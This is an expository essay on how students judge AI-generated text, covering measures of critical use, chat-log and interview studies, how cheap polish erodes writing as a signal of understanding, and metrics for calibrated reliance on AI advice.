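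An edit is poor evidence of critical use because it doesn't show why the student made it. Suppose two students, Ana and Ben, each receive the paragraph on growth limits and house prices. Ana opens the cited study, finds that it supports the paragraph, and pastes the paragraph in unchanged. Ben never looks at the study but replaces a few words to make the paragraph sound more like the rest of his memo. A teacher who counted edits would think Ben had been more careful. In Lee and Yu's study, many students who adapted suggestions kept the main idea and changed the rest to suit an audience or an assignment, which they could do without asking whether the idea was true.

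The written reasons are better evidence than the choice of button, but they can be uninformative. One student who accepted the suggestions wrote, "I found the responses to be appropriate and helpful." Accepting can be a considered decision, as Lee and Yu take such comments to show, but a student who had barely read the responses might have written the same thing. Another student wrote that they wouldn't know whether the chatbot's recommendations improved a presentation "until I complete test trials." This is a much better reason, because the student identified a test that could prove the recommendations wrong.

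The difference in evaluation scores was not significant, but the study had too few students to show that the groups were equally critical. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.6 to +0.9, on a measure where students typically differed from the average by a little over one point. The students who adapted could have been somewhat less critical or a good deal more critical. A study of this size can reliably detect only large differences, of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. The satisfaction result is also uncertain, because its interval starts just above zero and the result would not pass the stricter threshold that researchers often use when they run two tests.

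The chatbot also had no "Reject" button, so a student who rejected a suggestion, perhaps for excellent reasons, still had to choose between accepting and adapting it. The numbers are therefore weak evidence that editing is a bad measure, although the example of Ana and Ben shows that it can mislead.

### Asking people about their habits

Researchers can also measure critical use by asking people how they usually behave. Lau and colleagues developed a 13-item questionnaire for this, the Critical Thinking in AI Use scale, in six studies with 1,341 participants in total.

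The researchers first wrote questionnaire items and checked that the content matched what they wanted to measure. In the second study, they found three clusters of items that people tended to answer alike, which they called Verification, Motivation (to learn how AI models work and where they fail) and Reflection (on the wider consequences of relying on them). Two further studies showed that the three clusters also form one overall trait, that the scale works the same way for men and women, and that it is related to similar measures without duplicating them. In a fifth study, people answered the questionnaire twice, and their scores were reasonably stable.

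The sixth study tested whether scores on the scale were related to behavior. Participants used a GPT-powered chatbot in a fact-checking task, and those with higher scores were better at telling true claims from false ones. They also verified information in more ways and more often, and thought more deeply about responsible AI use. The accuracy result is the most valuable because people can't improve it by describing themselves generously.

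People who used AI often scored higher on average, as did people who were more open to experience, more extraverted or generally in a better mood. Lau and colleagues had expected the link with openness because of earlier research on critical thinking. The link with frequent use doesn't fit the idea that heavy users have stopped thinking, but frequent users may just feel more competent and answer the questions accordingly.

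A self-report scale has limits that good statistics can't remove. It measures what people think they generally do, and someone who generally checks sources may still skip it before a deadline. People also know which answers make them look good. The novices in Ma and colleagues' study, for example, tended to overstate how involved they stay when using AI. And the scale covers only part of what Lee and Yu's students cared about. A person could score high for checking sources and thinking about AI's effect on society, and still not notice that an accurate answer was wrong for the audience.

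People may also use criteria without realizing it. Lau and colleagues draw on a psychological theory called the heuristic-systematic model. According to this theory, people examine the content of a message when they have the motivation and ability to do so, and otherwise rely on simple cues such as fluent language or apparent expertise. Someone who accepts a paragraph because it reads smoothly will probably give its accuracy and relevance as the reasons. Good writing may therefore have influenced the students even though it isn't among the eight lenses.

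### What students type

Chat logs record what people did, without relying on their memory or self-assessment. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a full academic year of ChatGPT history from 36 undergraduates at an American research university, a total of 1,631 chats and 10,536 messages. The researchers coded 1,882 messages by hand and had GPT-4o label the whole set using the categories they had developed. In the samples they checked, GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with those of human coders (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

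Most of the use was quick and practical. The phrase "Group of answer choices", which students copy along with multiple-choice questions from online quizzes, occurred 1,391 times. "Is this right" and its close variants occurred ten times, "check my" eight times and "are you sure" six times. Searching for phrases misses students who asked the same thing in other words, but it would have to miss a great many of them to change this conclusion.

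Some students used ChatGPT to test their own interpretations. One was working out who narrates to whom in *Frankenstein*, in which the explorer Walton writes letters that contain Frankenstein's story, which in turn contains the creature's. Over 18 turns, the student built a diagram of the narration and checked it with ChatGPT, asking at one point, "shouldn't CN1 be walton". Another student gave ChatGPT a paper on hardware security section by section in a 71-turn chat, then used ChatGPT for self-testing. Only 10 of the 36 students used ChatGPT in these ways in any depth.

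A student who pastes in a quiz question needs the right letter. The *Frankenstein* student, who puts forward an interpretation, needs to find out whether the diagram is wrong, so a reply that exposes a mistake is more useful than one that agrees. ChatGPT can only help in this way if it doesn't go along with whatever the student suggests.

Even fewer students, seven of the 36, questioned whether ChatGPT's answers were reliable. Correcting a particular error was more common. A chemical engineering student deriving an equation for a tank noticed a missing term and wrote, "you forgot to include the density". But students who corrected a mistake rarely doubted the rest of what ChatGPT had told them. Students could run code to see at once whether it worked, but they judged ideas mostly by whether they sounded right given what they already knew. They often kept the structure of an answer and rejected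 some details.

The logs don't record what students did after closing the chat. When one student asked for recent young-adult fiction, ChatGPT made up a novel, with a plot and a publication date. The student asked where to find it, was told to try bookstores or libraries, asked one unrelated question and left. The student may have lost trust in the answer, which is what Ammari and colleagues infer from quiet exits like this, or may have gone to look for the book. A student who checked an answer in a textbook would also leave no trace of it in the log, so probably more students had doubts than the seven who voiced them.

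No student asked ChatGPT which version it was, whether it could search the web or whether it kept what they typed. Lau and colleagues' Motivation cluster covers curiosity about such things. The logs show no sign of it, though students could have looked up the answers elsewhere.

The logs are also old. In some of them, ChatGPT gave September 2021 as its knowledge cutoff, and the researchers labeled the messages with a model from 2024. ChatGPT's mistakes in the logs were often obvious, and students looked most closely at its answers after something had gone wrong. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, so students today may be prompted to check less often.

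### What the user wants from the answer

The *Frankenstein* student and the quiz-taker judged ChatGPT differently because they wanted different things from it. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked about this more directly in *From cognitive outsourcing to reallocation*, interviewing 38 undergraduates, half in Japan and half in China, about how they used AI for essays and reports outside class. The students opened their chat histories during the interview and explained what they did at each step.

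Sixteen students used AI to get assignments out of the way, especially boring ones. Thirty-one used it as a learning assistant, for example to find background information or revise a draft. Only eight used it as what Yan and colleagues call a cognitive partner, to discuss difficult papers or find weaknesses in an argument. The groups overlap because some students had more than one purpose.

Two of the chats show how much the criteria depend on the purpose. One student had to write a one-page report about a product that uses the Wiener filter, a method for removing noise from signals. The student asked for a topic, an outline of about one page, and then the text of four sections. At that stage, a reply was good if it was on the subject and the right length. Another student, writing about whether it is wrong not to attend school, read some sources and wrote the core of the essay before asking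 AI for a fuller draft. This student then complained that one of the AI's explanations was "too shallow", asked for three different viewpoints, and told it to point out problems in the text. These requests were about the reasoning, so a reply of the right length would not have been enough.

Many of the students who wanted help with learning still used AI mainly to get answers, which Yan and colleagues call an efficiency paradox. This may be partly because they didn't know what else to ask for. Several didn't know they could discuss a paper with an AI, and all 38 students lacked confidence in their ability to use it well. Their teachers had mostly told them not to copy and paste, with little guidance on what good use looks like. A student who thinks of AI as a better search engine will judge it by how quickly it finds an answer.

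### Whether the work is still one's own

Some criteria concern the person using AI rather than the text. For *Time, emotions and moral judgements* (2025), Bearman, Fawns and colleagues held 20 online focus groups with 79 students from four Australian universities. Many of the students distrusted AI output. Besides caring about mistakes, they wanted their work to come from themselves. One said of work somebody else had put together that "if it's not coming from me", then "it's not really me". Another said they had never used ChatGPT because everything it writes "sounds the same" and "I really like what I write."

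An AI paragraph can be accurate, relevant, original and fair and still be unacceptable by this criterion. Improving the paragraph wouldn't make it acceptable and, if anything, would make it more tempting to use.

The students meant different things by ownership. Some meant that the ideas were theirs, others that they had done the learning or had not become dependent on AI. A student can have one of these without the others. If the planning student thinks of comparing the county with one that had the recession but no growth limit, and then has a chatbot write up the comparison, the idea is the student's but the prose isn't. Bearman and colleagues suggest studying whether people own a piece of work to the extent that they can give convincing reasons for its ideas, sources and claims. This is close to Parsons's advice to sign only what one could defend. Ownership in this sense has the advantage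 that someone else can test it by asking questions.

Students also judged AI use by whether it would get them into trouble. Their universities' rules seemed vague or contradictory to them, so they relied on guesswork and their own sense of right and wrong. One student felt guilty and afraid about using AI in ways that seemed honest but technically broke the rules. Some students retyped AI sentences instead of pasting them, which takes longer and doesn't change the ideas. Others ran their work through a free AI detector because they believed their university would do the same, although none of the four universities used one.

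Focus groups are better at revealing people's values than their behavior. Students often mentioned others who had AI write a whole assignment, but nobody admitted to having done it, which isn't surprising in front of fellow students and university staff. Their comments about ownership are best taken as the standard they believe in, which they may not always meet. One student described feeling mostly relief when AI helped to finish an assignment under stress.

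### Whether the user understands more

None of Lee and Yu's eight lenses is about whether the user understands more than before. The closest is the comment that the chatbot "explained the concept well", but that praises the explanation. The gap is strange because students do course projects to learn. The study's design may be partly responsible, since the chatbot asked whether to accept or adapt a suggestion, and people naturally answer that by talking about the suggestion.

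The gap can matter even when the output does well under every lens. Suppose the planning student checks the house-price paragraph and finds it accurate, detailed enough, relevant, suited to the county board, practical, original, fair and responsible. The student should probably use it, but may still not understand why growth limits raise prices.

Some of the Australian students did worry about understanding. One felt slightly guilty every time he used AI, because he imagined sitting in an exam and not knowing the material. In *An accountability moment is what makes AI work for learning*, Dickinson and Marshall describe two students in the same focus group who both used AI for assessed work. One studied mathematics, knew that an exam on similar material was coming, and said, "So I do need to actually study". The other studied computing and faced no later test of understanding the work. Dickinson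 and Marshall think this explains why the two used AI differently. Two students aren't enough to prove it, but it is plausible that people are more likely to ask whether they understand something if they expect to have to show it.

Students can evaluate AI output often and still judge it wrongly. Carrigan's *What are the judgements which students are making as they use AI?* discusses a study in which Walton and colleagues had students walk them through their work on an assessment. The researchers looked for "judgment events", moments at which a student evaluates the AI or something it has produced. Carrigan likes this approach because it separates when and how often students make judgments from how good those judgments are.

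Walton and colleagues concluded that AI can help or hinder learning, depending on the circumstances, and that students' own accounts of what they learned can't be used to tell which happened. Carrigan points out that this is a serious problem for universities that ask students to declare how they used AI. It is also a problem for the students. A better way for the planning student to find out whether the house-price paragraph taught them anything would be to close the chat and try to apply it to the county with plenty of empty building land.

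## Telling better understanding from better wording

When the supervisor asked what had improved in the farmland memo, the prose was the easiest improvement to identify. People often mistake better prose for better thinking, partly because someone who wrote clearly about a subject had usually spent time on it. AI has weakened that link, but readers still tend to believe what they find easy to read.

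### What good prose used to show

Economists describe this link with a signaling model, which Michael Spence introduced in 1973 to explain why employers value education. An action can reveal something hidden about a person if it takes more effort or money for some people than for others.

Suppose that some authors understand their subject and others don't, and that a reader has only their writing to go by. Polished prose costs a strong author $c_S$ and a weak author $c_W$, in hours or money. Passing for a strong author is worth $B$. An author will bother to polish only if it costs less than $B$, so if

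$$c_S < B < c_W$$

the strong authors polish and the weak ones don't. The reader can then treat polish as a sign of understanding, even though it adds nothing to the argument.

Real authors don't divide so neatly. If a share $p$ of all authors are strong, and shares $s$ of the strong and $w$ of the weak produce polished prose, then by Bayes' rule

$$P(\text{strong} \mid \text{polished}) = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)w}$$

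Suppose half of all authors are strong, and 80% of strong authors and 20% of weak ones write polished prose. A polished text then has an 80% chance of coming from a strong author. If AI makes polishing so easy that both costs fall below $B$, almost everyone polishes. With $s$ and $w$ both at 95%, the chance is 50%, the same as before reading the text. The prose is better, but its polish no longer helps the reader judge who understands the subject. If weak authors use AI more than strong ones do, polish can even become a slightly bad sign. With 95% of weak authors and 80% of strong ones polishing, the chance drops to 46%.

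A reader in this position can look for tasks that are still easier for strong authors than for weak ones, such as answering unexpected questions about the text or, in mathematics, supplying a proof that a computer can check.

### What happened when polish became cheap

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this idea on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data covered 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on how well each one fitted the job, for instance whether it showed that the freelancer had read the posting. The rest of the score was for general qualities such as clear English and a professional tone.

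Before ChatGPT came out, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher helped a freelancer's chances as much as bidding $25.67 less, on jobs where the average bid was about $150. By 2024, it helped only as much as bidding $14.85 less.

Employers had been right to care about the proposals. Freelancers who spent longer on a proposal wrote one that fitted the job better, and they were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, even though the average proposal took only a minute and a half. Then the website introduced a tool that wrote proposals with one click. The average score for fit was 5.2 before ChatGPT and 11.9 for proposals written with the tool. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer scored lower. In the later period, scores no longer predicted which freelancers would do a good job. The time a freelancer had spent on the proposal still did, but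 employers can't see how long a proposal took.

Galdin and Silbert found no clear sign that employers would pay more for a proposal's general qualities, such as good English, even before AI. The model suggests this is because a freelancer can write one proposal well and paste it into fifty applications, so good English takes very little effort per job, even for a weak candidate. Tailoring a proposal took new effort for each job before AI could do that too.

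Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which employers learn nothing from written proposals. Employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often than before, and the least able fifth 14% more often. The real effect is probably smaller, since employers in 2024 still gave proposals some weight. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, followed the same website for five months after it launched the tool and found no change in overall hiring or in how many jobs freelancers completed. But the correlation between a well-tailored cover letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, presumably because employers couldn't tell the two kinds apart. Employers gave more weight to freelancers' records on the site, which are harder to fake but put newcomers at a disadvantage.

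Something similar has happened with scientific papers. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They estimated from the words in each abstract whether a language model had helped write it, and measured the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length. As a rough measure of quality, they checked which papers posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

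More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication for papers written without AI, but a lower chance for papers written with it. The same reversal appeared in 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference, where reviewers' scores provided the measure of quality.

AI makes prose easy to polish, which explains why complex prose would stop being a good sign, but not so easily why it became a bad one. Perhaps the AI-assisted papers with the most complex prose are those whose authors left the most to the AI. The detection method misses authors who edit AI text heavily, so many of those it detected probably edited little. Reviewers may also have recognized the style and disliked it. Since authors chose whether to use AI, the comparison can't show that AI made any paper worse. Long words and long sentences are also an odd measure of good writing.

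*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) takes a more favorable view. It concludes from 69,209 health informatics articles that AI assistance is not simply a marker of weaker scholarship. All the articles were in PubMed, an index of biomedical literature, so journals had probably already rejected much of the weakest work. The conclusion is compatible with the reversal, because good and bad papers can both have had help from AI, and an editor has to look at the methods to tell them apart.

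### Why easy reading feels true

In the signaling model, a sensible reader stops paying attention to polish once it takes little effort to produce. Employers on Freelancer.com partly did this, experienced ones more than others. But polish also affects readers even when they aren't judging how much effort the author put in.

Processing fluency is the feeling of ease or effort that comes with mental work such as reading or remembering (*Fluency, prediction and motivation* defines it similarly). People tend to think better of things that are easy to process, and to find them more believable. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment in which Reber and Schwarz showed people true and false statements in black or yellow letters on a white background. People judged the yellow statements, which were hard to read, to be true about as often as chance would predict, and the black ones more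 often than that, whether or not they were true. According to *Illusory implications*, repetition also makes a statement easier to process, so people rate statements they have met before as more true.

Readers also learn what good work in a field looks like, and AI can produce that appearance too. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, gives the example of a student who asks an AI why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. The right answer is that some of its energy turns into heat and sound as the ball deforms against the floor. If the AI replies that each bounce uses up some energy, a student who knows that energy is conserved will reject the answer at once. But the AI might cite the work-energy theorem and say that gravity does negative work on the ball as it rises, which dissipates a little of its kinetic energy. That is also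 wrong, because gravity restores on the way down all the kinetic energy it removed on the way up. A student who knows enough physics to find this mistake may still accept the answer because of its terminology.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has argued that people are quite hard to deceive. Kubsch accepts this for human speakers, because people who sound confident and keep being wrong lose their reputation, so a speaker's confidence is some evidence that they are right. A chatbot has no reputation at stake in any particular answer, and developers train it partly on what readers like. Kubsch's argument is theoretical, but some experiments have studied how people respond to well-written answers.

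Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested 301 American adults. In one part, 179 of them read questions with a language model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Some answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one, and some with only a remark about the model's confidence.

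People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers paired every right answer with every wrong one and counted how often a person had been more confident in the right one. Guessing would score 50%. People scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. The models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%, so these probabilities contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the models' standard explanations conveyed little of it.

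A long explanation is smoother to read than a bare answer and seems to offer more reasons, and either could have raised people's confidence. Most participants knew little about the subjects, and an expert might have learned more from the longer text by checking its steps. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are old, and the researchers chose questions that these models often got wrong. More of people's confidence would be justified with a better model, but its longer answers wouldn't necessarily help them tell which answers were wrong.

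In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues wrote false passages that sounded scholarly, including a history of silk with an invented "Hua Dynasty". They asked 81 people to rate passages from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). When the passages had no label, the false ones averaged 6.28 and the true one 5.78, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.43). One participant explained that the passages "sound believable and well written".

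This result is weaker than it appears. Among the unlabeled passages, the false ones were about silk and matcha tea, and the true one was about quantum computing, which may sound less believable to a layperson whether or not it is true. Only about a third of the participants rated the true one. Zhang and colleagues also excluded people who called themselves experts on the topics. The study shows that fluent falsehoods can earn fairly good ratings from readers who don't know the subject, but not that readers in general can't tell the difference. People did much better when a panel beside the text showed how many of its claims had been verified, but the researchers had ensured that the panel was always right.

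Asking an AI to judge the text doesn't avoid the problem either. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had three AI models review 504 papers in versions that expressed more or less confidence, and adding hedges consistently lowered the scores. An author who revised a paper to raise its scores would delete the words that show readers which claims are uncertain.

### What students notice in a draft

A reader with clear standards for ideas could apply them regardless of how well the prose was written. In *Student Evaluative Judgements of Writing and Artificial Intelligence*, Eaton, Harris and Vearncombe (2025) looked for such standards among 35 undergraduates at a large Canadian university. All had passed its first-year writing course, most within the past year.

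When interviewed about how they judged what AI gave them, most of the students found it hard to name any standard of quality, and over a quarter couldn't name any concept or skill from writing that applied to their work with AI. Several relied on intuition from having read similar texts. That alone doesn't mean they judged badly, since experts often can't list their criteria either.

The researchers then put 33 of the students in groups of four to six and gave each group a flawed draft to comment on and plan a revision for. Some groups got a draft written mostly by ChatGPT, and others got one that Eaton had written without AI. Both drafts jumped between topics and had missing links between ideas. Their deeper faults were that they left out a main part of the assignment, which was to relate a type of writing to the community that uses it, and that they relied on sources that didn't belong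 together.

The students were good at the structural problems. They asked for clearer topic sentences, a central argument and better transitions, often in terms they had learned on the course. But only five of the 33 noticed that the draft left out part of the assignment, although each group had a printed copy of the instructions, which most never looked at. Their 36 comments about sources were mostly about how to fit quotations into the text or whether to check a particular one. Only one student saw that the sources were incompatible.

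The results were much the same for the AI draft and the human one, so AI didn't cause this weakness, but it does make the weakness more harmful. A human beginner with muddled ideas will often produce a muddled structure too, which alerts the reader. An AI can easily supply the topic sentences and transitions these students asked for while leaving the incompatible sources in place.

The students may have been capable of more than they showed. Peer feedback usually means helping a writer improve what is there, and it can seem rude to say that the whole argument rests on the wrong sources. The students were also volunteers from a single university, and few of them would have studied the drafts' topic, AI and writing, in depth.

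### One paragraph before and after

Asking AI to change only the wording doesn't always stop it from changing the meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, along with an expert's comments on each, and had three AI models revise them. Some of the instructions asked for minimal edits or grammar corrections. By a numerical measure of similarity in meaning, the models changed the essays more than the students had in their own revisions, and all three models shifted them in a similar direction.

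In one essay, a student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A model that was supposed to correct the grammar removed the "perhaps" and changed the reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The new sentence is grammatical, but the reason now contradicts the student's conclusion.

The models saw the experts' comments even when the task was only to fix grammar, so the comments may have encouraged some of the changes. The models were also smaller, cheaper versions. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), models rewrote single claims and were told to preserve the meaning, and people who compared the versions agreed that changes in meaning were uncommon. But they disagreed about which claims had changed in meaning, so an author probably can't count on noticing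 every change by reading through the new version.

A more reliable method is to compare the two versions claim by claim. Suppose the planning student's memo also contains this paragraph about employment:

> Jobs might not suffer that much. I called ten employers in the county and eight said they'd stay if there was a growth limit. But those eight were all shops and clinics, which have to be near their customers anyway. The other two were warehouses and both said they would look elsewhere. So it probably depends what kind of jobs we mean.

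The student asks a chatbot to make it more professional and gets this:

> A growth limit is unlikely to harm local employment. In a survey of county employers, 80% said they would remain, reflecting strong confidence in the local economy. Although some logistics firms may consider other locations, growth in the town center will offset these losses.

| | Student's draft | AI revision | What changed |
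|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The effect depends on the kind of job | The limit is unlikely to harm employment | The claim is different and stronger |
| Evidence on who would stay | Eight of ten employers, all shops and clinics | 80% of employers in a "survey" | The number of calls and the kind of business are gone |
| Evidence on who would leave | Both warehouses would look elsewhere | "Some" logistics firms "may" do so | The evidence sounds weaker than it was |
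| Inference from the calls | Businesses that need local customers will stay | Employers will stay because they are confident | The explanation is new and has no support |
| Further claim | None | Town-center growth will make up for lost jobs | The claim is new and has no support |
| Wording | Chatty | Formal and shorter | This is polish |

The student asked for only the last row but also got the other five. The change from "eight of ten" to "80%" is the hardest to object to because the arithmetic is correct. But a county board that reads "80% in a survey" will imagine a survey much larger than ten phone calls.

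The revision does contain an idea the student hadn't thought of, which is that a growth limit might create jobs in the middle of town if it pushes new building there. The idea is worth looking into, but the student has no evidence for it yet and shouldn't present it as a finding.

### Three tests of understanding

Comparing the two versions shows how the text changed. To find out whether they understand the subject any better, the student can put both versions away and try three things.

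The student should first restate the point and its reasons without help. They could use the draft to explain that shops and clinics will stay because their customers are nearby, while a warehouse can serve the same region from the next county. If they used the revision, they could repeat that growth in the town center will offset losses in logistics, but they couldn't tell a colleague how many jobs that growth would create.

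A student with a good memory could pass that test, so the student should also apply the point to a new case, such as a neighboring county where most people work in warehouses and call centers. The draft's reasoning suggests that a growth limit could cause that county to lose many jobs, while the revision suggests that about 80% of employers would stay there too. If two versions of a paragraph lead to different predictions about the same case, they differ in more than wording.

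It also helps to ask what would show that the point is wrong. The draft's explanation would be doubtful if warehouses in counties with growth limits stayed as often as shops do, and the student could look for figures on that. "Strong confidence in the local economy" is much harder to test, since employers could stay for any number of reasons and the phrase would seem to fit them all. The claim about the town center is easier to refute, because job figures could contradict it, but the student would have to collect them first.

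The student has to actually do these tests, preferably aloud or on paper, because people often overestimate how well they understand something. This takes a few minutes, which is too long to spend on every paragraph but not on the one the recommendation depends on. A student who passes all three tests could still be wrong about the warehouses, because ten phone calls are thin evidence.

### When better wording improves thinking

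Many writers would object to separating wording from thought, as this section has so far. They would say that they find out what they think by writing, and that a search for the right word is often a search for the right idea. The planning student's draft uses "jobs" loosely. Tightening the word would force the student to decide whether the county cares about the number of jobs or about jobs for people who already live there. The word "offset" in the revision could be useful in the same way. In trying to defend it, the student would notice that they had never asked how many people the two warehouses employ, and would have to find out.

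An AI can help with this if the student asks it to point out vague words instead of replacing them. Its reply might include a question about whether the student had called any firms that were thinking of moving *into* the county. The student had called only ten employers already there, and those calls can't reveal anything about firms that would never come. Answering that question would improve the student's understanding a good deal, even if the paragraph came out longer and clumsier.

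The case for using AI to improve wording is stronger for people who write in a second language. In the signaling model, polish was a fair signal of understanding only if it was harder for weak thinkers to produce. It was also harder for anyone who hadn't grown up with English, so readers underrated many people who understood their subject. Some of the information readers lost when AI made polish easy was therefore wrong. Better wording can also help readers follow these writers' arguments, which they need to do to judge them.

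Kusumegi and colleagues' results fit this. After researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions began to use AI, they posted 43% to 89% more papers than similar researchers who didn't, depending on the repository. For researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the increase was 24% to 46%. Names are a crude way to guess someone's first language, and more papers don't necessarily mean better ones. Kusumegi and colleagues also worry that reviewers who can't rely on prose to judge a paper will give more weight to famous names and institutions, which would put many of the same researchers at a disadvantage again.

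How much the writer edits the AI's draft also seems to matter. Freelancers on the job site mostly sent their AI-written letters with little or no change. But when Cui and colleagues compared letters by the same freelancer, an extra standard deviation of editing time was associated with a chance of an offer 0.29 percentage points higher, when the average chance was a little under 0.5%. Freelancers may take more care over jobs that suit them, so the editing may not explain the whole difference.

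People can also feel more confident in their edits without producing a better text. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people edited scientific abstracts written by either a person or an AI. Those who started from AI text were more confident in their edits, mostly because they found the text more readable. When the editors didn't know the source of the text, reviewers were about equally likely to accept both kinds of edited abstract.

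There is more reason to worry when AI supplies the initial ideas as well as the wording. Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot however they liked. They report an increase of nearly 70% in neutral essays among those who had the chatbot write much of the essay. These people chose to rely on the chatbot, so they may have had weaker opinions from the start. But someone who begins with a fluent, balanced essay can easily adopt its position without noticing that they never formed their own.

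A second-language writer can guard against this by first listing the main claims and reasons in whatever language comes easiest, then asking AI to put them into English. They can then check the English against the list. If "perhaps" was on the list and isn't in the translation, they can put it back.

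## How calibrated reliance is defined and measured

Even a student who compares drafts claim by claim will accept some wrong AI answers and reject some right ones, so one mistake is poor evidence that someone relies on AI badly. If an AI is right 95% of the time on some kind of question, it is sensible to accept its answers, even though about one in twenty will be wrong. Researchers therefore look at many decisions and compare a person's choices with the best ones available. They use several measures, and the same person can do well on one and badly on another.

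### Trust that matches the system

The idea of calibrated reliance is older than chatbots. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed research on autopilots, factory controls and other automatic systems, and argued that people's trust should match what a system can do. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators at some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

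Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's capability. Trust also needs resolution, meaning it changes a lot when capability changes a lot, and specificity, meaning it applies to particular functions of the system and particular moments. A planning student who trusts a chatbot equally to fix commas, cite studies and interpret county law may be about right on average. But this trust has poor resolution, so it won't help the student decide which of the three to check.

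Asking people how much they trust an AI is a weak way to measure how much they rely on it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between how much participants said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice was only 0.43, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Most researchers who study reliance therefore record behavior.

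### Answering twice

Behavior can be ambiguous too. If a student and a chatbot both say that a growth limit raised house prices, the student may have relied on the chatbot or may have already known it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions with a chatbot's answer already on the screen, and measured how often they agreed with it when it was right and when it was wrong. The researchers randomized which answers were wrong, so they could compare the two rates fairly, but they couldn't tell whose minds the chatbot had changed.

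Most experiments get around this by having participants answer alone, see the AI's answer, and then answer again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found some version of this design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, summarize the results of such an experiment in two ratios. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of their own errors that people correct when the AI is right:

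$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{own errors corrected by following right advice}}{\text{own errors on which the AI was right}}$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of their own right answers that people keep when the AI is wrong:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{own right answers kept against wrong advice}}{\text{own right answers on which the AI was wrong}}$$

Someone who always chose correctly between the two answers would score 100% on both ratios. The ratios exclude questions on which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because it is impossible to tell whose judgment the person relied on.

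### A hundred questions

Suppose the planning student answers 100 yes-or-no questions about what housing studies found, and a chatbot answers them too.

| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Student right | 50 | 10 |
| Student wrong | 30 | 10 |

The student would score 60 alone, and the chatbot scores 80. After seeing the chatbot's answers, the student accepts 24 of the 30 good corrections and keeps 4 of the 10 right answers that the chatbot disputes. That is a RAIR of 80% and an RSR of 40%, and the final score is

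$$50 + 0.80 \times 30 + 0.40 \times 10 = 78$$

The student gained 18 points from the chatbot, but would have scored 80 by copying all its answers. Choosing the correct answer whenever either of them had it would have scored 90, since both were wrong on 10 questions.

Low reliance is therefore a bad goal. The student who thinks about each answer ends up with fewer of the chatbot's errors than the copier does, 16 against 20, but still scores lower because they also reject six good corrections. If a teacher then warns the class about chatbot errors, the student may become more suspicious, abandoning only two of the 10 disputed right answers instead of six, but accepting only 15 of the 30 corrections. The student's score would then fall to 73. A student who never followed the chatbot would lose no right answers to it, but would score only 60.

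Copying works here because the chatbot is 20 points better than the student, so this doesn't justify copying in general. The student may not know the chatbot is better. A student who copies also learns nothing about housing and won't notice if the chatbot does worse on the next set of questions.

Researchers disagree on how many times the student overrelied. By the older method, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, the student accepted 16 of the chatbot's 20 wrong answers, or 80%. Schemmer and colleagues' method excludes the ten questions on which the student had made the same mistake unaided, so the rate is 6 out of 10, or 60%. The rate of underreliance is 7.5% by the first method and 20% by the second. Of the 22 studies in the review, ten used the first method, ten used the second, and two used a third, so readers need to check the denominators before comparing rates from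 two papers.

Schemmer and colleagues say that people show appropriate reliance only if they do better with the AI than they or the AI would alone, so the student would have to score more than 80. This definition seems too strict for some situations. If nothing distinguished the chatbot's errors from its right answers, the student would do best to follow it every time. Schemmer and colleagues accept this, but by their definition that student would not be relying appropriately.

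### Following too often, or at the wrong times

Schemmer and colleagues tried out their ratios on 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations from the AI, participants had an RSR of 72% and a RAIR of 30%. This means they gave up a right answer for wrong advice 28% of the time, and gave up a wrong answer for right advice 30% of the time. Switching on a random three out of ten disagreements would have produced almost the same result. The researchers took the RSR as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice, but participants were reluctant to change their minds whether the advice was right or wrong.

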